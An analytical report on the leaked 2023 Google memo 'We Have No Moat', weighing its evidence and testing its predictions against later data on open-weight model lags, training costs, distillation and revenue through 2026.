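# The leaked Google memo "We Have No Moat" and whether its prediction held

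## What did the memo say, and how good was its evidence?

"We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" is an internal Google document from the spring of 2023 about competition in artificial intelligence. In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that protects a company's business from competitors. The document's author argued that freely available language models, which outsiders were improving within days of one another, would overtake the products of both Google and OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The document became public in May 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, when Google was under pressure to show that it had not lost its lead.

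An anonymous person shared the memo on a public server of the chat service Discord and gave permission to republish it, which the research firm SemiAnalysis did on 4 May. Patel and Ahmad (2023) wrote in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* that they had verified the document and changed only the formatting and some links to internal pages. A day later, Love, Metz and Alba (2023) reported in Bloomberg's *‘We have no secret sauce’* that the author was Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google. They wrote that Sernau had posted the document on an internal system in early April and that Google employees had then shared it thousands of times. Sernau did not respond to their request for comment.

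The memo's dates are slightly inconsistent. Sernau wrote that "barely a month" had passed since the beginning of March, which would mean he was writing in early April, but the timeline at the end of the published text runs to 15 April. Sernau or a colleague probably extended the document after it first circulated, though this is inferred from the dates alone.

### The LLaMA leak

A trained large language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it. ChatGPT is a closed model because OpenAI keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only through its own service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Sernau called such models "open source", a term that strictly also requires open code and information about the training data.

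On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, or weights. Meta published the code but gave the weights only to approved researchers and government organisations, Fortune (2023) reported. On 3 March, a download link appeared on the web forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Anyone could now experiment with the models, though Meta's licence still ruled out commercial use.

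People quickly began adapting LLaMA. By 12 March a programmer had it running on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, though too slowly to be useful. On 13 March a group at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions, and a second programmer showed how to repeat that training within hours on one consumer graphics card. Five days later LLaMA ran at a practical speed on a MacBook's ordinary processor, because its weights had been compressed to four bits each. More chatbots followed, with reported training costs of $100 to $300. At the end of March the chip company Cerebras released its own models, which Sernau took to mean that outsiders no longer depended on LLaMA.

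### The argument and its testable claims

Sernau's case starts from cost. LLaMA gave outsiders a capable model to work from. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, had become so cheap that almost anyone with an idea could try it for about $100 in less than a day. Each person could also build on what the last one had done, and Sernau expected these small gains to add up until they outweighed the head start of a much bigger model. Google, meanwhile, kept training giant models from scratch, which discarded the improvements made to the previous ones. Outsiders also had data to train on, since small, carefully chosen datasets seemed to work well and many were free to download.

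Sernau concluded that few customers would pay for a product with usage restrictions if a free one of similar quality had none. He thought secrecy would not protect Google either, because its researchers kept leaving for competitors and laboratories all over the world could now afford to do leading research. He recommended that Google publish the weights of some smaller models and try to own the platform that others built on, as it had with the Chrome browser and the Android phone system.

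He also cited Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, as a precedent. It had attracted marketplaces, user interfaces and product integrations that OpenAI's closed DALL-E never got, and he thought DALL-E had become steadily less relevant. He acknowledged that it remained to be seen whether the same would happen with language models.

The memo contains at least five claims that later events can test:

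1. Open models will overtake closed ones. Sernau wrote that they "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI "unless they change their stance", so the forecast assumes that OpenAI stays closed.
2. Small models that people improve quickly will beat giant ones in the long run.
3. People will not pay for a restricted model when a free, unrestricted one is comparable in quality.
4. Meta is the "one clear winner", because most of the outside work used LLaMA's architecture and Meta could put the results straight into its own products.
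5. Control over how people use language models "is a fiction", because anyone with a forbidden purpose can pick up a free model.

None of these claims comes with a date. Sernau wrote only "eventually" and "in the long run", and he never defined winning. Eclipsing OpenAI might mean higher test scores, more users or more revenue, and open models could lead on one of these while trailing badly on the others. The third claim, about what customers will do, applies only once the free models are no longer clearly worse.

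### LoRA, and why its updates seemed to add up

The second claim rests on a particular technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. A model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original matrix *W* and trained a correction to add to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with

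*W* + *BA*

in place of *W*. If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, is small, and the user chooses it. *B* starts out as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before; training then changes *A* and *B* and leaves *W* alone.

A 5,120 by 5,120 matrix holds about 26.2 million numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them. At rank 8, *B* holds 5,120 × 8 = 40,960 numbers and *A* holds the same number, for a total of 81,920 trained numbers, or 1/320 of the full matrix. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices, at rank 4, and cut the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Training needed less than a third as much memory as ordinary fine-tuning.

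The drawback is that a single update can only change the model in a limited way. The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, and the product *BA* can never have a rank above *r*. A sum of updates can have a higher rank. Two rank-8 updates can add up to a rank of 16, and 640 of them could in principle reach 5,120, the maximum for the matrix in the example. This is why Sernau called LoRA "stackable". One contributor could teach a model to follow instructions, the next could add dialogue and a third could add tool use, and together these updates could in time change the model as thoroughly as full retraining.

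The algebra is right, but it shows only that a large change is possible. It does not show that the changes will be improvements, or that later ones will leave earlier ones intact. Hu and colleagues had the more modest aim of adapting models to single tasks, such as summarising conversations or turning questions into database queries, where they matched ordinary fine-tuning. To switch tasks, they proposed subtracting one update and adding another, rather than accumulating updates.

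### Three chatbots

For the claim that open models had nearly caught up already, Sernau relied mainly on comparisons of three chatbots with ChatGPT.

Vicuna came from a group of students and professors at several universities, who fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. To test it, the Vicuna Team (2023) had GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, write questions in eight categories, and selected ten from each. GPT-4 also judged the answers, comparing two chatbots at a time and scoring each out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. Sernau put this result into a chart, which *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) described on the day the memo was published. The chart showed LLaMA at 68%, Alpaca at 76%, Vicuna at 92%, Google's own chatbot Bard at 93% and ChatGPT at 100%. Sernau added labels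 giving the time between LLaMA and Alpaca as two weeks, and between Alpaca and Vicuna as one week.

That chart is weaker evidence than it looks. Plain LLaMA had no training in conversation and often failed to do what the user asked, yet it still got 68%, so the scale leaves little room between a poor chatbot and a good one. The 68% matches LLaMA's score relative to Vicuna multiplied by Vicuna's score relative to ChatGPT, and does not come from comparing LLaMA with ChatGPT directly. The "one week" between Alpaca and Vicuna is also doubtful. Sernau dated Vicuna to 19 March, but its makers announced it on 30 March, 17 days after Alpaca. They called their evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and code, two of Vicuna's own weak points. Sernau himself called the method suspect.

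Vicuna's $300 cost also leaves out the training of the LLaMA model it was built on. The money paid for one day on eight data-centre processors, or 192 processor-hours, already rather more computing than the memo's "beefy laptop" suggested. By the Vicuna Team's own figures, LLaMA had taken 135,000 processor-hours. Outsiders were making a small addition to a model Meta had paid to train, and the cost of that training matters a great deal to who can compete.

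Human judges compared Koala, a model from the University of California, Berkeley, with ChatGPT. Sernau wrote in a heading that real humans could not tell the two apart, and reported that people preferred Koala or had no preference more than half of the time. Counting ties in a model's favor inflates its score. ChatGPT, which Sernau acknowledged had a slight edge, would also have passed 50% on this measure.

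The result closest to parity with ChatGPT came from Open Assistant, a project in which more than 13,000 volunteers wrote and rated conversations. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that its model won 48.3% of preferences against ChatGPT's 51.7%, based on 5,889 comparisons, with ties left out. The comparisons covered only 22 prompts, and the project recruited respondents through its own Discord server and social media, where one would expect to find its supporters. Sernau listed the result under the heading "Open Source RLHF at ChatGPT Levels", but the model in the survey had not been trained with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which rewards a model for answers people like. It was a fine-tuned version of Pythia-12B, an open model unrelated to LLaMA, and the project's RLHF models were still in development.

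The results for individual questions show that some of the apparent parity in quality was a preference for a chatbot that does not refuse. When asked how to build a bomb, ChatGPT refused, while Open Assistant gave a warning and some vague general steps, and won by 219 votes to 86. ChatGPT also declined to guess whether Joe Biden or the podcaster Joe Rogan would win a street fight. Open Assistant picked Biden, for his experience and height, and won by 188 to 70. Without these two questions, its overall share falls from 48% to about 46%. On a request to fix a faulty piece of code, where the answer is either right or wrong, Open Assistant lost by 214 to 27. These results are decent evidence for Sernau's third claim, about restrictions, but poor evidence that the open model was as capable.

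### Ability or style?

In May 2023 the makers of Koala followed up with a more careful experiment to test whether copying ChatGPT's answers had given open models its abilities or only its manner. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) cited the leaked memo as an example of the belief that closed models would soon have no advantage.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" reports fine-tuning three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, on varying amounts of ChatGPT output. The largest dataset had 150 million tokens (word fragments), and most of the output came from conversations that users had shared publicly. About 70 paid raters then compared the answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. The first result agreed with the memo, as the raters judged around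 70% of the imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

Tests with known answers gave a different picture. On general knowledge, programming and factual questions, the broad imitation data brought no improvement over the untouched base model, and sometimes made it worse. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Base model | No ChatGPT data | Broad ChatGPT conversations | ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions |
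|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The models had picked up the form of ChatGPT's answers. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitator explained a machine-learning method in the same tidy layout as ChatGPT but got all of it wrong. Raters without expertise or much time missed such errors, and GPT-4 showed the same pattern when used as a judge. This weakens both the Vicuna result, which relied on GPT-4's judgments, and the Koala result, which relied on human preference.

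The table also casts doubt on the idea of stacking. The smaller LLaMA lost seven of its 17 points on factual questions after a round of conversational training, so fine-tuning can lower performance as well as raise it. Using a larger base model steadily improved results, but adding more imitation data did not. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the way to improve open models was to build better base models, and that companies with a large lead in data, computing power or algorithms could keep it.

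Their results do support Sernau in one respect, which is that cheap training on a narrow task works well. With 6,000 generated examples, the 13-billion-parameter model closed most of the gap with ChatGPT on that kind of question (right-hand column). Gudibande and colleagues also thought that companies that only fine-tune someone else's model on private data were easy to copy. Their experiment covered only small base models and the simplest form of imitation. They expected imitation to be more useful to a developer with a strong base model, and companies have since used distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, in that situation.

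### Replies in 2023

Patel and Ahmad, who published the memo, wrote above the text that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with it, and promised their subscribers a separate reply. Willison, a software developer who had been writing about running language models on personal computers, was much more impressed. He thought the analysis would hold up even if the document turned out to be fake, and concluded from it that the ability to train large models on expensive hardware was much less of an advantage than people had assumed.

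Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, responded for Google in a July interview for The Verge's *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle* (2023). He thought the memo was real and disagreed with its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail. Given Google and DeepMind's record, he expected them to keep producing breakthroughs. The head of the division could be expected to say roughly that, and it does not address Sernau's point that breakthroughs leak out when the people who make them leave. Hassabis also said that people who could never build a powerful system themselves might still be able to adapt a published one for malicious purposes, a matter Sernau had treated as settled.

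The most useful reply came on 5 May from a Stanford laboratory that was helping to build open models. Hazy Research (2023) agreed that the big companies' technical moats were eroding, and suspected that people had overstated them in the first place, but did not think the same of their business and resource moats. Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into its search engine Bing, yet the post's author, a regular user of ChatGPT, still knew few people who searched with Bing. A better model had not been enough to draw them away from Google. The post also gives a reason to doubt that a company can own the ecosystem around a technology by publishing it, as Sernau hoped Google would and expected Meta to. Google had released its machine-learning software TensorFlow publicly, and for a while it looked unbeatable, but researchers moved to PyTorch because its developers listened to them more.

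## How far behind the closed frontier have open-weight models been?

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the two on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic scored 368. Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier.

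The score gap here is 31 points, and the time lag is 93 days. The lag is easier to interpret, since a point on an index means little outside that index. It also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and no better open-weight model appeared afterwards.

Raschka also calculated how far behind the closed frontier earlier models were when their weights came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in mid-2026. Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026. The lags show no steady trend.

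### How Epoch AI counts the lag

A small difference in scores can be chance, and a lag in days hides this. The research group Epoch AI dealt with the problem in an analysis of May 2026. It used its own Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, take the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
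2. Compare it with the models that held the overall record at earlier dates.
3. Find the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better than the open-weight model.
4. Count the days since then, and average the result over the whole period.

Epoch used the bootstrap to decide what counts as "significantly better". Many times over, it drew a new set of benchmark results at random from the real ones, so that some results dropped out and others appeared more than once, and recalculated every model's score. If the open-weight model beat the older record holder in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch counted it as having caught up.

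The average lag was four months. The test is easy for open-weight models to pass, since one that loses 94% of the trials still counts as level with the closed model. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.60. The first closed model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.45. The previous best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, had scored 150.21. That makes the lag 153 days, or five months. But the scores are uncertain by several points. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.44 to 159.28, and its range for GPT-5.2 Pro, which took the record on 11 December, is 150.15 to 162.75. If Kimi K2.6 passed the 5% test against GPT-5.2 Pro, its lag would fall to 130 days at most.

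The score gap over the same five months averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points equal roughly seven months of progress. This is closer to the six-month figure than to the four-month one, which suggests that the headline number somewhat understates how far behind open-weight models were.

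In October 2025, Epoch AI had reported an average lag of about three months for the period since January 2023, with a score gap of 7 points. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence of a trend, because Epoch had used a slightly different method for the earlier estimate and its 90% interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months.

### Three rounds of catching up

SemiAnalysis, which published Sernau's memo, returned to the question in August 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that one set of benchmarks cannot cover the whole period, because developers improve on each test until it no longer separates good models from better ones. It divides the period into three eras and uses tests that people cared about in each. The best result in an era counts as 100, and a model's overall score is the average of its results on that scale.

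In the first era, companies mostly made models larger, and the tests covered school mathematics, general knowledge and short programming problems. Meta's Llama 2, released two months after the memo became public, scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Open-weight models did not close that gap until July 2024, about 20 months after the launch of ChatGPT, when Llama 3.1 405B scored 86. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1, close to the 95.5 of GPT-4o, the last closed leader of the era.

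The second era began on 12 September 2024 with a preview of OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The tests changed to competition mathematics and specialist questions. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months later and was 12.1 points behind, compared with 35.8 for Llama 2 at the start of the first era. An updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after the o1 preview.

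Since late 2025, the most important tests have been for agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software or researching online. Cloutier and colleagues start this era with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months, scoring 56.3. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months, scoring 72.4.

Cloutier and colleagues concluded from these figures that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era. Three cases are weak evidence for such a pattern, and the result depends on which closed model they measure from. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and matching it took six months, about 70% of the previous 8.5. Their choice of Opus 4.5 is reasonable, since most experts regard it as the first reliable agent, but it gives a shorter catch-up time.

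Catching up with the first model of an era is also much easier than catching up with the frontier. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Closed developers have sped up too. Cloutier and colleagues put the average time between frontier releases at 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals shows that open-weight models needed about 2.8 closed releases to catch up in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third, so by this measure they have not gained on the frontier.

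Epoch AI's index covers the same years on a single scale. The table below uses the scores Epoch published in May 2026 and measures each lag from the first closed model that scored at least as high, as in the Kimi K2.6 example.

| Date | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Score gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | LLaMA 65B, 109.32 | GPT-4, 125.96 | 16.64 | no earlier closed scores |
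| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, 129.05 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.00 | 0.95 | 33 days |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.86 | o1, 142.83 | 2.97 | 34 days |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.46 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.45 | 6.99 | 229 days |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 151.60 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.73 | 6.13 | 153 days |

When Sernau was writing in April 2023, the gap was more than twice the 2026 average. It narrowed over the next 15 months, much as he had predicted. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was practically level with the best closed model, and it stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini that September, after which the gap widened again.

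The individual lags in the table depend heavily on small score differences and on the choice of index. GPT-4o scored 128.91 on Epoch's index, 0.14 points below Llama 3.1 405B. If GPT-4o had scored slightly higher, Llama's lag would have been 71 days, the same as Raschka's figure, instead of 33. The two indexes also disagree about DeepSeek-R1. On Epoch's index, R1 was clearly better than the o1 preview, and only the finished o1 of December 2024 was ahead of it. Raschka counts R1's 130-day lag from the release of the preview.

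### Why the estimates disagree

Open-weight models lag further behind on private benchmarks, whose makers keep the questions secret. A 2026 comparison of eight private and nine public benchmarks measured how long open-weight models took to match a given score after a closed model first reached it, using scores usually spaced five percentage points apart. The lag was 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. In both groups, it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

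This contradicts the idea that the catch-up time halves, but it agrees fairly well with the table above, where the lags for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 are much longer than those of 2024 and early 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison took almost all its data from Epoch's collection. The comparison also ended before Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the 64 days that Raschka found in November could mean the lag has since shrunk.

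Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the agent tests that Cloutier and colleagues selected. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier at release and matched only models older than Fable 5. SemiAnalysis's own staff still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. Cloutier and colleagues attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, and largely to the limits of benchmarks as a guide to real work.

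Training towards the tests probably explains most of the difference between public and private results. A developer can train a model on practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score by more than its general ability. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do it more aggressively, and warns that its four-month estimate may therefore be too low. Some of the difference may also come from the subjects the private tests cover. All three benchmarks that the comparison classed as reasoning were private, and reasoning had the longest lag of any category.

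Other errors make open-weight models look worse than they are. To keep their questions secret, people running private tests often avoid the Chinese developer's own service and use another company that hosts the same model and promises to store nothing. Subtle faults in how these companies run the model sometimes lower its score. Some private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, which could have helped its models reach a given score earlier and made the lag look longer.

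Counting unreleased models would instead make the gap longer, because all of these studies date a closed model from its release, and its developer has had it for longer. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Fable 5. Amazon Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after Fable 5 was released, so on that estimate it was 289 days behind Anthropic. Cloutier and colleagues point out that such delays are not new, so they cannot explain why open-weight models seem to be catching up faster than before.

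Newer tests fall between the public and private figures. In a September 2026 test listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs of half-built IKEA pieces. A month later, Epoch found a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. For tasks that developers have not specifically prepared for, a lag of half a year or somewhat more therefore seems more likely than the two or three months in Raschka's latest figures.

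### Models that fit on one graphics card

Sernau's claim that small models would beat giant ones needs a separate test, because the open-weight models that came closest to the frontier are also very large. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion. Both are far larger than the models people were adapting on laptops and single graphics cards in 2023.

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that frontier performance took 6 to 12 months to reach models that run on one gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost just under $2,500. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. The best closed model by then, xAI's Grok 4, scored 87%.

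Epoch also used ratings from LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, which is similar to the evidence Sernau relied on. An August 2023 version of Vicuna, the chatbot he had put at 92% of ChatGPT's quality, is rated 1,145 and GPT-4 is rated 1,275. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Vicuna about 32% of the time. In July 2025, a 30-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba was rated 1,382 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,458, so voters would prefer the smaller model about 39% of the time. Small models had moved closer to the frontier in voters' preferences but were still behind. Epoch adds that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

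Epoch's scores from 2026 show a similar lag. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch AI lists as the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters. At four bits per weight, a model of that size needs about 17.5 of the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory, though the compression may reduce its quality somewhat. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.88 on Epoch's index. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first closed model to reach that level, had done so 11 months earlier. Qwen 3.5 Flash also beat GPT-4.5, the largest of OpenAI's GPT models, which had come out a year earlier and scored 137.71. But on the day Qwen 3.5 Flash was released, the best closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was almost 12 points ahead of it.

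Some small models have improved very quickly. In April 2026 Alibaba announced Qwen3.6-27B and said that it beat the company's previous 397-billion-parameter open-weight flagship on all the major coding benchmarks. In *Qwen3.6-27B*, Willison (2026) ran a 16.8-gigabyte compressed version on his own computer; the old flagship takes up 807 gigabytes. The coding results are Alibaba's own, and coding benchmarks are among the easiest to train for.

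In a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 in late 2027, and called this a conservative estimate. GLM-5.2 caught up with GPT-5.2 on SemiAnalysis's tests for agents. If Osman is right, GPT-5.2's December 2025 abilities will take about two years to reach a gaming computer, at least twice the lag Epoch measured in 2025.

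## Who trained the models that came close, and did customers switch?

Companies trained the models that came close, usually from scratch and at great expense. Meta was first, followed by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. Sernau had expected volunteers to get there by improving small models for about $100 an update, and in a memo heading he called retraining from scratch "the hard path". Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of models. All the heavily used models there, open and closed, came from companies rather than universities, non-profit organisations or individuals.

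### What the training runs cost

One way to compare training runs is by the number of arithmetic operations they took. A common rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count when estimating training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

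| Model | Operations in training | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, March 2023 (fine-tuning only) | at most 2.2 × 10²⁰ | about $300 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ | more than $100 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | about $62 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.6 million |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | no published figure |

These figures come from different kinds of sources. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the GPT-4 cost in a remark, and Epoch AI estimated the number of operations. For Llama, Meta reported 30.84 million processor-hours, priced here at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own, less powerful chips. The GLM-5 estimate applies the rule of thumb to Z.ai's figures of 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens. OpenAI has published no figure for GPT-5, though Epoch AI thinks it took less computing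 than GPT-4.5, the model before it.

Even DeepSeek-V3, famous for its low training cost, took about 15,000 times as much computing as Vicuna's fine-tuning. Sernau was partly right that developers would stop throwing away their earlier work. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, by continuing to train Kimi K2 instead of starting again. But the extra training used about 15 trillion additional tokens, far more than volunteers with laptops could manage.

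DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers the final training run of V3, including a short stage of fine-tuning at the end, but in early 2025 many people took it for the cost of building a ChatGPT rival. In its technical report, the company calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million processor-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and test runs, and the figure also omits salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the training of R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on top of V3. DeepSeek later put that additional training at $294,000, which supports Sernau's view that adding an ability to a good existing model can be cheap, although someone had to pay for V3 first.

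### How much did distillation help?

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, lets a follower use some of the leader's work without paying for all of it. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents on the practice. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model.

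Sernau advised Google to invest in "more aggressive forms of distillation" to carry abilities from one generation of its models to the next.

The dispute is over how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI consider it central. Their report *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies used grey-market intermediaries to get around regional blocks and shared bulk-bought subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data obtained through distillation.

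Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July, when American officials raised it in Chengdu. According to a US official, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. The official also told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of these sources is neutral, and AsiaOne names none of them.

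The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work, but the amount of data a company collects does not measure how much its models improved. Billions of tokens is also a small amount for a full training run. Even 100 billion would be less than 1% of what DeepSeek used for V3. Such data can greatly improve a model at the end of training, as it did for R1-style reasoning in many smaller models, but it cannot replace the main run.

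Some of the dates also conflict with the agencies' claim about DeepSeek. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1. At least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after DeepSeek first released V3 and R1. Those eight could have contributed only to later versions, so the list does not explain the breakthrough of January 2025. The claim about Kimi K3 is easier to believe. The agencies wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. SemiAnalysis was reporting test results for Kimi K3 by 21 August, so Moonshot probably used this data in the last stage of training.

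Distillation probably shortened the lag considerably, but these companies also had to be good at training large models. If the agencies are right about its importance, open models largely depend on work that the closed developers pay for, as Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. A company in that position can follow closely but will find it hard to overtake. But this would also support Sernau's argument, because a technical lead is a weak moat if competitors can partly copy it by asking the product questions.

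Copying leading models may be getting harder. *What comes next with open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that a coding agent's answers are less useful to a developer trying to catch up than a chatbot's were. The simulated tasks in which the agent practised matter more, and its developer can keep those hidden.

### Did people stop paying?

Customers did not switch. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion. Anthropic's share was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the company filing described in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's was about $10 billion, a figure that *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes to its president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's sales are less certain than Anthropic's. In October, *OpenAI annualized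 revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put them at an annual rate of $50 billion.

Anthropic's high revenue does not mean that its business is safe. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, mainly because of expensive short-term computing. It also told investors that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Revenue would otherwise have grown by $6 billion, so they reduced its growth by about a tenth. Some of the pressure to lower prices may come from open-weight models, though OpenAI and Google also compete with Anthropic on price.

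Sernau's claim was about free models of comparable quality, so a more direct test is which models people choose when they have access to both open and closed ones. OpenRouter offers both, and a customer can switch between them by changing the model's name in a request. Nagle and Yue combined its records from May to September 2025 with prices and benchmark scores. Open-weight models handled 21% of the tokens and brought in 4% of the revenue. In one week of September, Anthropic's models earned $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while models from DeepSeek, the leading open-weight developer, earned $76,000.

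Weighted by use, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, and open-weight models cost $0.23. Competition between hosts explains much of this difference. Any company with enough computing power can offer an open-weight model, and 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while GPT-5 was available only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. "Free" in the memo means free of a licence fee. Somebody still has to pay for the computers, and most users do so by paying a host.

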